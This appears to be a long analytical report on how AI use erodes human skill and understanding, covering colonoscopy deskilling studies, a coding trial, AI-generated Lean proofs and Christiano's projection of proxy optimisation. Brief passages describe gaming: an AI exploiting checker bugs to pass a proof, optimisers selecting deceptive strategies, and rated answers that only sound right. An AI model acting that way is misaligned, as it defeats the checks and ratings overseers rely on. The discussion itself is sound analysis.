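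Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for companies that use AI to build AI. An independent examiner would choose a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, who could not use AI to answer. For each important aspect of the work, at least one of them would have to be able to explain it. If nobody could, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until somebody understood it. A bank could use the same kind of audit for its payments code.

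A few audits would be enough to detect a widespread problem. If a fraction f of projects would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure, but if only one in twenty would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Nobody has yet tried the scheme at a leading AI company, and a company racing others might prefer a lenient examiner. But the scheme would measure how well staff understand what their company's AI produces, which the studies of output leave out. According to Bodkin and colleagues, no leading AI company publishes figures on this.

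### The five questions

People could understand nearly every part of this software, but perhaps nobody understands a growing share of it. Human programmers also copied code they didn't understand, but whoever wrote it had usually understood it. With AI, code can go into use without anyone ever having understood it. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, says "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". This supports the intensification view, although the cause is that people lack time to read the code, not that the code is impossible to understand.

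People have a good chance of recovering the understanding, at least at first. They have the code, and they also have the instructions people gave the model if the company keeps them. A record of what someone asked for in March 2026 would be far more helpful than the comment "per JM, 3/84". Where the model made a choice that nobody asked for, there is no human reason to find, but people can still decide whether the choice was a good one. Recovery takes more work as the amount of unread code grows, and it is hardest during an outage, when there is no time to read.

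People still do much of the work of maintaining AI code. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) reports that humans made 83 per cent of 1,543 later changes to files that AI agents had created. People in those projects were still used to working by hand, but one Anthropic employee said in 2026 that he had not written any code himself for about five months. A company that has used AI to expand its software quickly may also have too few engineers to maintain it without AI, however skilled they are. It could keep the essential programs running only if it knew which ones they were.

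Software production still needs people for now, and the small rise in releases that Demirer and colleagues found suggests how much. Anthropic expects that once AI writes code as well as people do, people will stop writing it and only review it. Reviewers could still reject a bad change, but only if they had time to read it. Keeping a reviewer in the process provides little oversight if that person approves forty changes a day without comment.

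Software companies shared many components before AI, so a fault in a popular one could affect thousands of products, but companies could find the fault by searching for the component's name. If one model makes the same mistake in thousands of separately written programs, the faulty code may look different in each, and there is no list of where it is. An AI that recognised the mistake could search for it in all of them if somebody had first noticed it in one.

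## Colonoscopy with and without AI: what people can still do when the tool is removed

A company that lets AI write its software may find after some years that its engineers are out of practice. Most of the fallbacks in the earlier cases relied on people who still had the necessary skills, such as the operators who restarted the Spanish grid. To test whether people who work with AI keep their skills, researchers can take the AI away and measure how well they do. The best-known test of this kind comes from colonoscopy. The worry that people lose skills this way is more than forty years old.

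### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how engineers automating an industrial plant may regard its operators as unreliable and want to remove them, but leave them the tasks that the engineers can't work out how to automate. The operators also have to watch the machinery and take over if it fails.

An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. This skill fades without use, and automation removes the easy cases on which operators used to practise. An expert who has spent years watching the controls may therefore handle them like a beginner. He will probably have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

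Knowledge of how the plant behaves has the same problem, because people learn it by acting on the plant and seeing the results, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

Even a motivated person can't closely watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Keeping a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the person watching it, that person has no good standard for judging its decisions.

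Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short part of each shift, or having them practice on a simulator, although a simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. At one plant she knew of, the night shift switched the process to manual whenever the managers were away. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

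Her argument doesn't settle how quickly skills fade, or whether they fade when a machine only assists. Colonoscopy is a good case to study because the doctor does the whole examination with or without AI.

### Detection in Poland before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large intestine with a camera and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI detection software marks suspicious spots on the live video during the examination.

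*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The software then switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared unaided examinations from roughly the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived, while the doctors were getting used to it.

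Before they had the AI software, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, on days without it, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggested that the doctors had come to rely on the software and were less focused without it, citing an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they used AI.

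This was an observational study, and it had no comparison group of centres that never used AI. If s is the change in the doctors' unaided performance that AI caused, and c is the change that would have happened anyway, the study measured only their sum:

c + s = 22.4 − 28.4 = −6.0.

If different patients and busier clinics lowered detection by two points, AI lowered it by four.

The clinics performed 1,382 examinations in total in the second period, up from 795 in the first, because Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022 and they used the spare capacity for patients on their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed from earlier ones, and the doctors may have been in more of a hurry. The researchers had no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which might have shown whether they were rushing.

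The mix of patients also changed. More were men, who tend to have more adenomas, and Budzyń and colleagues stressed that this should have raised the detection rate. They were also slightly younger, though, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, which should have lowered it. After adjusting for sex and age, the researchers still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31 per cent lower. But the age adjustment only separated patients under 60 from those 60 or older, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

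The detection rate fell more among the five women doctors, from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, than among the fourteen men, from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent. The women account for about two thirds of the detections lost relative to each group's earlier rate. The rate fell at all four centres, and it fell furthest at those that started highest, which Budzyń and colleagues said could be regression to the mean.

The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per examination. The doctors may therefore have missed mainly less dangerous growths, but they found too few advanced ones in either period to rule out a moderate change.

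### Replies and later studies

In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors were reallocating their skills. A doctor who can count on AI to spot polyps may spend less effort on spotting them and more on exposing the whole lining of the intestine. They considered this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when the AI is off or wrong, and they proposed scheduled practice without it, which is close to Bainbridge's advice. They also wrote that the study shows reallocation already happening, but this goes too far, since it did not measure where the doctors put their effort. The researchers who ran the study replied that their work was hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to find out whether the effect was genuine.

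A larger study found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
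|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided detection rate changed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the plausible change in the odds of detection ranged from a 24 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise, so a loss as large as the Polish estimate looks unlikely in Norway.

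The two studies, which share an author, Yuichi Mori, may both be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear with time. The Norwegian measure also excluded the smallest polyps. AI made no significant difference to the experienced Norwegians even when they were using it, so perhaps they never relied on it much.

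The result for the less experienced doctors is weaker evidence. They were still learning during the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

A three-year Japanese study also found that unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. The same researchers' *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) nevertheless says that studies of deskilling differ too much to allow firm conclusions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

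A temporary lapse in attention now seems more likely than a permanent loss of skill, and different patients or heavier workloads may explain part of the Polish result. But a temporary lapse would still matter in an outage because, as in Poland, the doctors working on the first day would have been using AI the day before.

### The gain while AI is on

Hospitals use the software because it finds more adenomas. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* cites a pooled analysis of 21 randomised trials with more than 18,000 patients, in which the detection rate was 44.0 per cent with AI and 35.9 per cent without. That gain of 8.1 points is larger than the Polish loss of 6.0. If AI is on for a share p of examinations, the average change in the detection rate is

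8.1 × p − 6.0 × (1 − p),

which is positive when p is above about 43 per cent. On these figures, a hospital that lost its AI for a few days a year would still come out well ahead.

The calculation may overstate AI's benefit. Budzyń and colleagues point out that those trials exaggerated the gain if using AI on some examinations also made doctors worse at unaided ones. If their unaided performance fell as much as it did in Poland, AI would improve on the original standard by only 2.1 percentage points and would have to be in use about 74 per cent of the time to break even. In Poland, the detection rate with AI was 25.3 per cent, below the original 28.4 per cent.

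The gain also depends on who uses the software and what it finds. The everyday-setting study, itself a randomised trial, found no significant increase in adenoma detection among experienced doctors. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), a Taiwanese trial with 1,356 participants, found a significant increase in only one subgroup, and very small adenomas accounted for most of that increase.

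Trainees seem to benefit more from AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combines five trials and finds that they detect more adenomas with AI, but reports that the effect on their later unaided work is still unknown. Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving AI to trainees first because they gain most. By Bainbridge's argument, trainees are also most at risk from relying on it, because they haven't yet acquired the skill.

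### Learning a skill with AI at hand

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial with programmers to test whether people learn less when AI helps them. They recruited 52 people who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could also use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Afterwards everyone took a 27-point quiz without AI.

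The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average. Shen and Tamkin give this as 17 per cent, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15 per cent. The largest gap was on questions about finding faults in code. The programmers without AI had run into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group. They had to solve those errors alone, which probably helped them learn.

The AI group was not significantly faster on average, because some members spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI did not. Results within the AI group varied greatly with how people used the assistant.

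| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

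These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the more curious or capable people may have asked better questions. Random assignment supports the overall difference between the two halves, but it doesn't show that asking for explanations caused the higher scores.

The trial lasted about an hour, and the participants didn't need to remember Trio for a job. The trial also can't show whether a human helper would have had the same effect. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years' coding experience. People without AI scored higher at every level of experience. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it had little reason to want this result.

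The pilot studies produced some accidental evidence of dependence. In the first, 35 per cent of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, the researchers warned participants more explicitly, and about 25 per cent still did.

School mathematics shows a similar pattern. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with about a thousand high-school students, in which access to a GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48 per cent but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17 per cent. It also describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while AI assessed and guided their attempts, and they improved substantially. Because AI coached people in that trial rather than doing the work for them, whether it weakens or builds a skill may depend largely on whether the person still does the practising.

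Some skills may not be worth keeping. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) accept that calculators are worth having even if they slow people's mental arithmetic, because calculators are reliable and do one narrow job. They worry more about language models, which are less reliable and take over writing, reasoning and judgement at once. People need those abilities to notice when the model is wrong. The programmers' weakness at finding faults is a small example of this problem, since companies expect people to check code that AI writes.

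### Losing the supplier

A company can also lose access to its AI while its staff are as skilled as ever. In August 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, OpenAI said it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. When a company has several weeks' notice and other developers sell similar models, it mostly has to deal with switching. Users get no such notice before an outage. In June 2025 a routine update to OpenAI's servers disrupted ChatGPT for much of a day, and most users could only wait, turn to another model or do the work themselves.

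The effect of an outage on people's work is hard to measure because nobody knows what they would otherwise have produced. A rare chance to estimate it came in the spring of 2023, when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority objected to the service. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe. In their first analysis, of more than 8,000 people, output in Italy fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while interest in tools for getting around the block rose. In a later analysis of more than 36,000 people, experienced programmers got less routine work done, but less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code.

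ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, so few people had built their work around it or had time to lose skills. The same block today would affect companies whose AI agents write most of their code, and the Italian figures are a poor guide to how much it would disrupt them. A second supplier would help such a company if the first had an outage, but it wouldn't help programmers who had never learned to find faults in code, and they might not notice that they lacked this skill until both suppliers were unavailable.

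### The five questions

Doctors know what an adenoma looks like, even if nobody can fully explain how the software recognises one. When the software marks a spot, doctors can look at it themselves, and a laboratory can examine any tissue they remove, so not knowing how the software works does little harm. It matters more when the software misses something, because the doctor gets no sign that there was anything to check.

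The Norwegian results suggest that experienced doctors who stop using AI either keep their skill or soon regain it, which supports the extension view. People who never learned the skill would need experienced teachers, as newcomers at Los Alamos do. None of these studies has lasted long enough to show what happens once the people who trained before AI have retired. The projections below address whether a whole society could reverse such a loss of skill.

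A doctor can continue a colonoscopy immediately if the AI is removed, because the doctor is already performing it. Even if AI caused the entire decline in Poland, the doctors still found adenomas at about four fifths of their earlier rate. Programmers who had the assistant write everything seem much less able to work without it, which supports the intensification view in cases where AI does the whole task.

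Colonoscopy needs a doctor to guide the instrument, so hospitals will keep training people who see the inside of the intestine every day. Bainbridge expected people to keep a substantial role in automated systems, partly because the public would not accept dangerous systems that ran without them. Public demand for human involvement may protect jobs in hospitals and cockpits, but there is little sign of it for most office work or software.

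Skills used to decline at different times in different hospitals, so a hospital short of experienced staff could borrow some from another. If all hospitals use the same detection software, their doctors may get out of practice at the same time, and a faulty update like CrowdStrike's could then disable the software everywhere at once. If hospitals staggered their days without AI, some doctors would always have recent practice working unaided.

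## Mathematical proofs too long for one person, and proofs by AI

Some of the proofs that AI produced in 2026 could each take a whole career to read, so mathematicians can't judge them for themselves the way a doctor can judge a spot that detection software marks during a colonoscopy. They can still have good reason to believe such a proof if ordinary software has checked every step. In mathematics, it is therefore unusually easy to separate knowing that a result is correct from understanding why. Proofs too long for one person existed before AI, and the best-known example is the proof of a theorem that about a hundred people worked on together.

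### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is, roughly, a collection of moves that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations that leave a shape looking the same. A regular hexagon has six of these. They break down into a group of two moves and a group of three, much as 6 is 2 × 3. The 60 rotations of an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, don't break down this way, and mathematicians call such a group simple. Finite groups are built from finite simple groups roughly as whole numbers are built from primes, except that the same simple groups can combine to form different groups.

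The classification theorem lists every finite simple group. The list has 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions, the largest of which, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. The hard part was proving that there are no other exceptions. About 100 authors contributed to the proof, which takes up more than 10,000 pages in some 500 articles, most of them published after 1955.

Daniel Gorenstein, who coordinated much of the work, announced in the early 1980s that the classification of finite simple groups was finished. But the proof for one class, the quasithin groups, was in a long unpublished manuscript by Geoffrey Mason that turned out to be incomplete. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,200 pages. By then, mathematicians had been using the theorem for about twenty years. In 2008 Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon fixed a smaller omission,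 caused by a miscalculation about one of the groups that belong to no infinite family.

Aschbacher argued in 2005 that a proof of this length almost certainly contains errors, but that any given error is almost certainly easy to fix, so the theorem is very probably true. Suppose there are n errors and each has an independent chance q of being beyond repair. The chance that all of them can be repaired is

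(1 − q)ⁿ.

With 500 errors, this is about 95 per cent if q is one in 10,000, but only 61 per cent if q is one in 1,000. The argument therefore holds only if q is tiny, and the people best placed to judge that have spent years with the proof and know what its mistakes tend to be like.

Most of the surviving experts are now over 70. In the 1980s Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Solomon began writing a shorter proof, of perhaps 5,000 pages, in one place and in a sensible order. Gorenstein died in 1992, two years before the first volume came out. Ten volumes had appeared by 2023, but the work was unfinished. If the new proof is never finished, later readers will still have the original articles, but they may have nobody to ask which ones they need and which known mistakes don't matter.

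### Thurston's empty field

In his essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston described how this kind of knowledge disappears. In the 1970s he had proved several striking theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years people were leaving the subject, and some advised students to avoid it because they thought Thurston was solving all its problems. Thurston thought many good questions remained, but he had written his papers for readers who already shared his background, and newcomers found them forbidding. By 1994, he thought, few mathematicians understood foliations as well as the experts had in the 1970s, although the papers were still available.

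Thurston concluded that mathematical understanding is held mainly by the community of people thinking about a topic, with documents as support. One specialist can explain to another in a few minutes what takes many pages to write down. Naur held a similar view of programs. When Thurston later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining his ideas and left more of the theorems for others to prove.

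He also recalled the reaction to the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 by using a computer to check a large number of cases. In his view, people had little doubt that the theorem was true, but they wanted to understand why.

### What Lean checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that code was correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Proving that the sum of two even numbers is even goes roughly as follows.

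1. Someone writes a definition: n is even if there is a whole number k such that n = k + k.
2. Someone writes the statement: if a and b are even, then a + b is even.
3. A person or an AI supplies a proof. If a = r + r and b = s + s, then k = r + s will do.
4. Lean expands this into a complete chain of elementary steps, including the rearrangements of a sum that a human author would skip.
5. The kernel, a small program inside Lean, checks each step against fixed rules and a few axioms. If the proof had offered r + s + 1, the kernel would have rejected it.

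The kernel checks a proof the same way no matter who wrote it, but it can't check whether the definition in step 1 is the right one. If the definition let k be a fraction, 3 would be even, because 3 = 1.5 + 1.5, and Lean would accept a valid proof of a worthless theorem. People have to read the definitions and the statement and decide whether they express what was meant. They also have to work out what, if anything, they can learn from the proof.

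The kernel can have bugs too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes how AI models became very good at finding these bugs during 2026, which led to a short spike of discoveries in Lean and other proof assistants. Some people worried that an AI asked for a hard proof might exploit a bug instead, though Breitner has not seen one do this unprompted. Lean's developers encouraged outsiders to write more independent checkers, and there are now 36. Breitner wrote one that comes with a proof of its own reliability.

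### The proofs of autumn 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced that a fluid can do this if a smooth outside force acts on it, which the official problem allows. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and another model took 17 more hours to write it in Lean. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces the approach to two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

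The Lean code compiled, and mathematicians generally believe the result, but the paper is hard to learn from. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, complained in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that its 166 pages didn't explain which parts were important and which were routine. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A mathematician who studies the paper may therefore be studying an argument that Lean has never checked.

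On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation in which the company gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 45 per cent of the papers came with some Lean code, and around 400 had none. The next day, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error and revised fourteen others; none of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code.

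Lean code written by an AI also needs tests before anyone relies on it, for example to check that it proves the right statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, warned on 12 November that nobody had yet systematically run these tests on OpenAI's release. The release therefore contains hundreds of claims of varying reliability, and an outsider can't assume the formalised ones are settled.

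The checking went much further for the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, ζ, whose zeros determine how far the prime numbers stray from their average spacing. The hypothesis is that, for every complex number s,

if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is ½.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified the proof in their communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of volunteers had compiled it. Two separate tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, and several checkers in different programming languages accepted it. According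 to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Andrew Sutherland at MIT found that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, with no extra assumptions.

The formal statement deserves particular trust because Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported writing one for Mathlib before this proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. An expert also needs to read only the statement and the definitions behind it, which are far shorter than the proof.

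Hardly anyone understands the proof itself. Alpöge chose the approach, but he wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me", and that his summary of Claude's parts of the argument might make no sense. He says the work with Claude filled more than 250,000 pages, which he has not released. A mathematician who read 20 pages every working day would need about 50 years to read them all.

Two further claims can't yet be fully checked. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a paper claiming that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force, but left out a file of numerical data that a key step depends on. OpenAI also claims to have solved part of another Millennium problem, about the Yang–Mills theory in physics, but is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists examines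 it.

### Safer dependence, or too many answers

A reader of an ordinary proof relies on the author, the referees, and everyone whose theorems the author cites. Human checking is slow and can be inconclusive. When Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, his referees worked for years and reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct. The gap in the classification of finite simple groups lasted two decades. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* mentions that mathematicians were still working through Alessandro Maria Masullo's 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, when volunteers had finished checking Alpöge's.

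With a Lean proof, Hardwig's layman is better off than usual. He doesn't have to judge Claude's honesty or Alpöge's competence, because he can download the proof and run a checker written by someone independent of both. He still depends on the people who wrote the checkers and the definitions. But a great many proofs use the same ones, so experts have a strong reason to examine them closely. On this view, relying on a checked proof by an AI is safer than relying on most unchecked work by people.

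Human mathematicians can also have their own papers verified. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions for doing this with a subscription to a leading AI model.

Critics argue that people wanted more from mathematics than correct answers. Almost nobody had doubted the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians had hoped that a proof would give them ideas to use elsewhere. In Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Brian Conrad of Stanford calls it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author doesn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defends Alpöge, arguing that Alpöge found the right volume in a library of every possible book and never claimed to have written it. The work of explaining the proof can now begin.

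If one expert needed three months to absorb each of the 372 families of results in OpenAI's October release, that release alone would take 93 years of expert time. OpenAI's outside advisers on mathematics called the release the start of a process, because people would need time to fit the results into what they already know, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026).

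Thurston's experience suggests that they may not try. He proved theorems so quickly and explained them so badly that other mathematicians left his field. AI could drive people out of many fields at once, while they are still developing their ideas. Willison quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who fears that even a rumour of progress now attracts enough AI effort to solve a problem before the original research has matured, and that mathematicians may therefore stop sharing promising directions.

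Whether people learn from a formal proof seems to depend on how much of the work they do. The mathematician Peter Scholze had proved a theorem so complicated that he wasn't sure he had it right, so he asked Buzzard whether Lean could check it (Quanta Magazine, 2021). A team led by Johan Commelin did so and simplified the proof along the way, without fully understanding it (Lean, 2026). By contrast, Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines, while Buzzard was leading a human project to do the same. He told The Next Web that the result taught him nothing about mathematics (*The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*). The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial who had to resolve their own errors also seem to have learned more.

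The first view looks right for someone who only needs the Riemann hypothesis to be true, such as a mathematician whose theorem assumes it. It is weaker for the October papers, whose statements are new and which few people have examined. The loss of understanding could eventually undermine the checking as well. Lean leaves only one job entirely to people, which is judging whether a formal statement means what it should. People learn to do that by understanding the subject, so if nobody works on foliations, nobody will notice a subtly wrong definition of one.

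### Checking where there is no formal proof

Lean works because mathematicians can write down exactly what they want to prove, and because checking a proof is much simpler than finding it. Some practical problems are like this. An AI might produce a railway timetable by a method that nobody can follow, but a short program can confirm that no two trains are due on the same stretch of track at the same time.

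Formal methods are harder to apply to government rules, because somebody first has to turn the law into exact statements. In the old COBOL systems, there may be nobody left who knows what some of the rules are for. Still, Mehta notes in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that French researchers have used formal methods to catch bugs in software that calculates family benefits.

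In engineering, a proof applies only to a model of the world. The Navier–Stokes equations treat water as perfectly continuous, but real water consists of molecules, so it will not reach infinite speed even if a proof checked in Lean shows that a solution of the equations does. The designers of Spain's automatic grid defences could have correctly proved that the defences would work in a shortage of supply, but that proof would not have helped against the high voltage of 28 April 2025.

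Medicine's closest equivalent to Lean is the clinical trial, but trials take years, cost a lot, and produce results that apply only to patients like those who took part. If an AI proposed a thousand new drugs in a week, hospitals would have no quick way to tell which ones were good. For a judgement such as whether to close a school, there may be no agreed test. So the safety of AI-written mathematics is a poor guide to the safety of AI in these fields, except where people can isolate a part of the problem that is exact enough to check.

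### The five questions

Each part of the classification had an author who understood it, even if some parts had very few other readers. Nobody can yet say this of the Riemann proof. Each of its steps is simple enough to follow, but a reader may have no idea what a million of them achieve together. This supports the intensification view with respect to understanding, although the checking makes the gap in understanding much less dangerous than it would be in hospital software.

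Mathematicians have a good chance of gaining the missing understanding. The whole argument is available, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has circulated a draft explanation of the methods behind the proof. Alpöge expects most of his argument to become unnecessary once somebody finds a simpler one. AI could help by shortening and explaining proofs, and it might do the same for the classification before its experts are gone. But it can't supply the experts' unwritten sense of which ideas matter unless somebody asks them in time.

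No human team could take over checking the proof's 17 million lines, but the proof no longer depends on Claude. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, anyone with a copy could still verify it. That is a great advantage over relying on a rented model, as the insurer does to judge its claims. To keep the copy usable, people have to either maintain the code or keep a checker that can still read it, because early versions of Lean often broke libraries written for previous ones.

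Producing proofs now takes fewer people. Alpöge steered the search for the Riemann proof, whereas nearly all the October results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. People still have a role under the Clay Institute's rules, which allow a prize to be considered only after a solution has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it. On 22 November, the institute's website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved.

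An error in a widely used theorem affects everything built on it, which was as true of the classification as it is of AI-written proofs. Independent checkers help contain faults in Lean because they are unlikely to share the same bug. They don't protect against a wrong definition in Mathlib, because every checker would accept it and the error would carry into every proof that used it.

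## Projections of a society run by AI systems

Two influential projections describe how people might lose control of a society in which AI does most of the work. In the first, AI systems pursue measures such as reported crime and exam results too well. Governments and companies rely on such measures because nobody can write down exactly what makes a city safe or a school good. In the second, people lose influence when nobody needs their labour. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls dangers of this kind systemic, because they come from how AI fits into society and don't require any single AI system to behave badly. Both projections are arguments about the future, so the evidence for them is less direct than for the earlier cases.

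### When AI pursues what people can measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano described what he thought would go wrong if people failed to build AI systems that try to do what their developers intend, though he expected people to succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe.

He starts by distinguishing goals that people can measure quickly from goals that they can't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error doesn't work the same way for helping Bob decide whether Alice would be good for the country, because no quick result shows whether the advice was sound. Reducing reported crime is likewise easier to measure than preventing crime. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives more everyday examples, such as measuring test scores when the aim is education and counting steps when the aim is health.

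Christiano expected machine learning to widen this gap, because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep whatever scores best. Suppose that one strategy in 10,000 deceives people, and that deceptive strategies score higher than honest ones. Officials who try ten strategies have about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a deceptive one. A program that tries 100,000 has a chance of

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰,

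which is more than 99.99 per cent. It would then select a deceptive strategy although nobody had asked for one. The numbers are invented, and the program would also find better honest strategies than the officials did. The trouble arises only if deception scores higher.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, asked in a comment whether this was a forecast or a description of the present. He thought institutions were already bad at pursuing anything they couldn't measure in the short term, and that the problem predated machine learning. The Prussian foresters, for example, planted a forest to suit their tables. Another commenter, Tobias Baumann, asked why AI should make the problem worse, since a general intelligence should also be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano replied that machine learning mostly meant trying things and doing more of what worked, but he agreed that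 advanced AI need not be like this.

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* identifies the premise this exchange depends on, which is that the gap between easy and hard goals is much larger for machine learning than for people and their institutions. The premise looks weaker now than it did in 2019, because language models can follow vague instructions that earlier systems couldn't. But developers train these models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which are also a measure, and a model can earn a good rating with an answer that only sounds right.

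### How people could stop noticing

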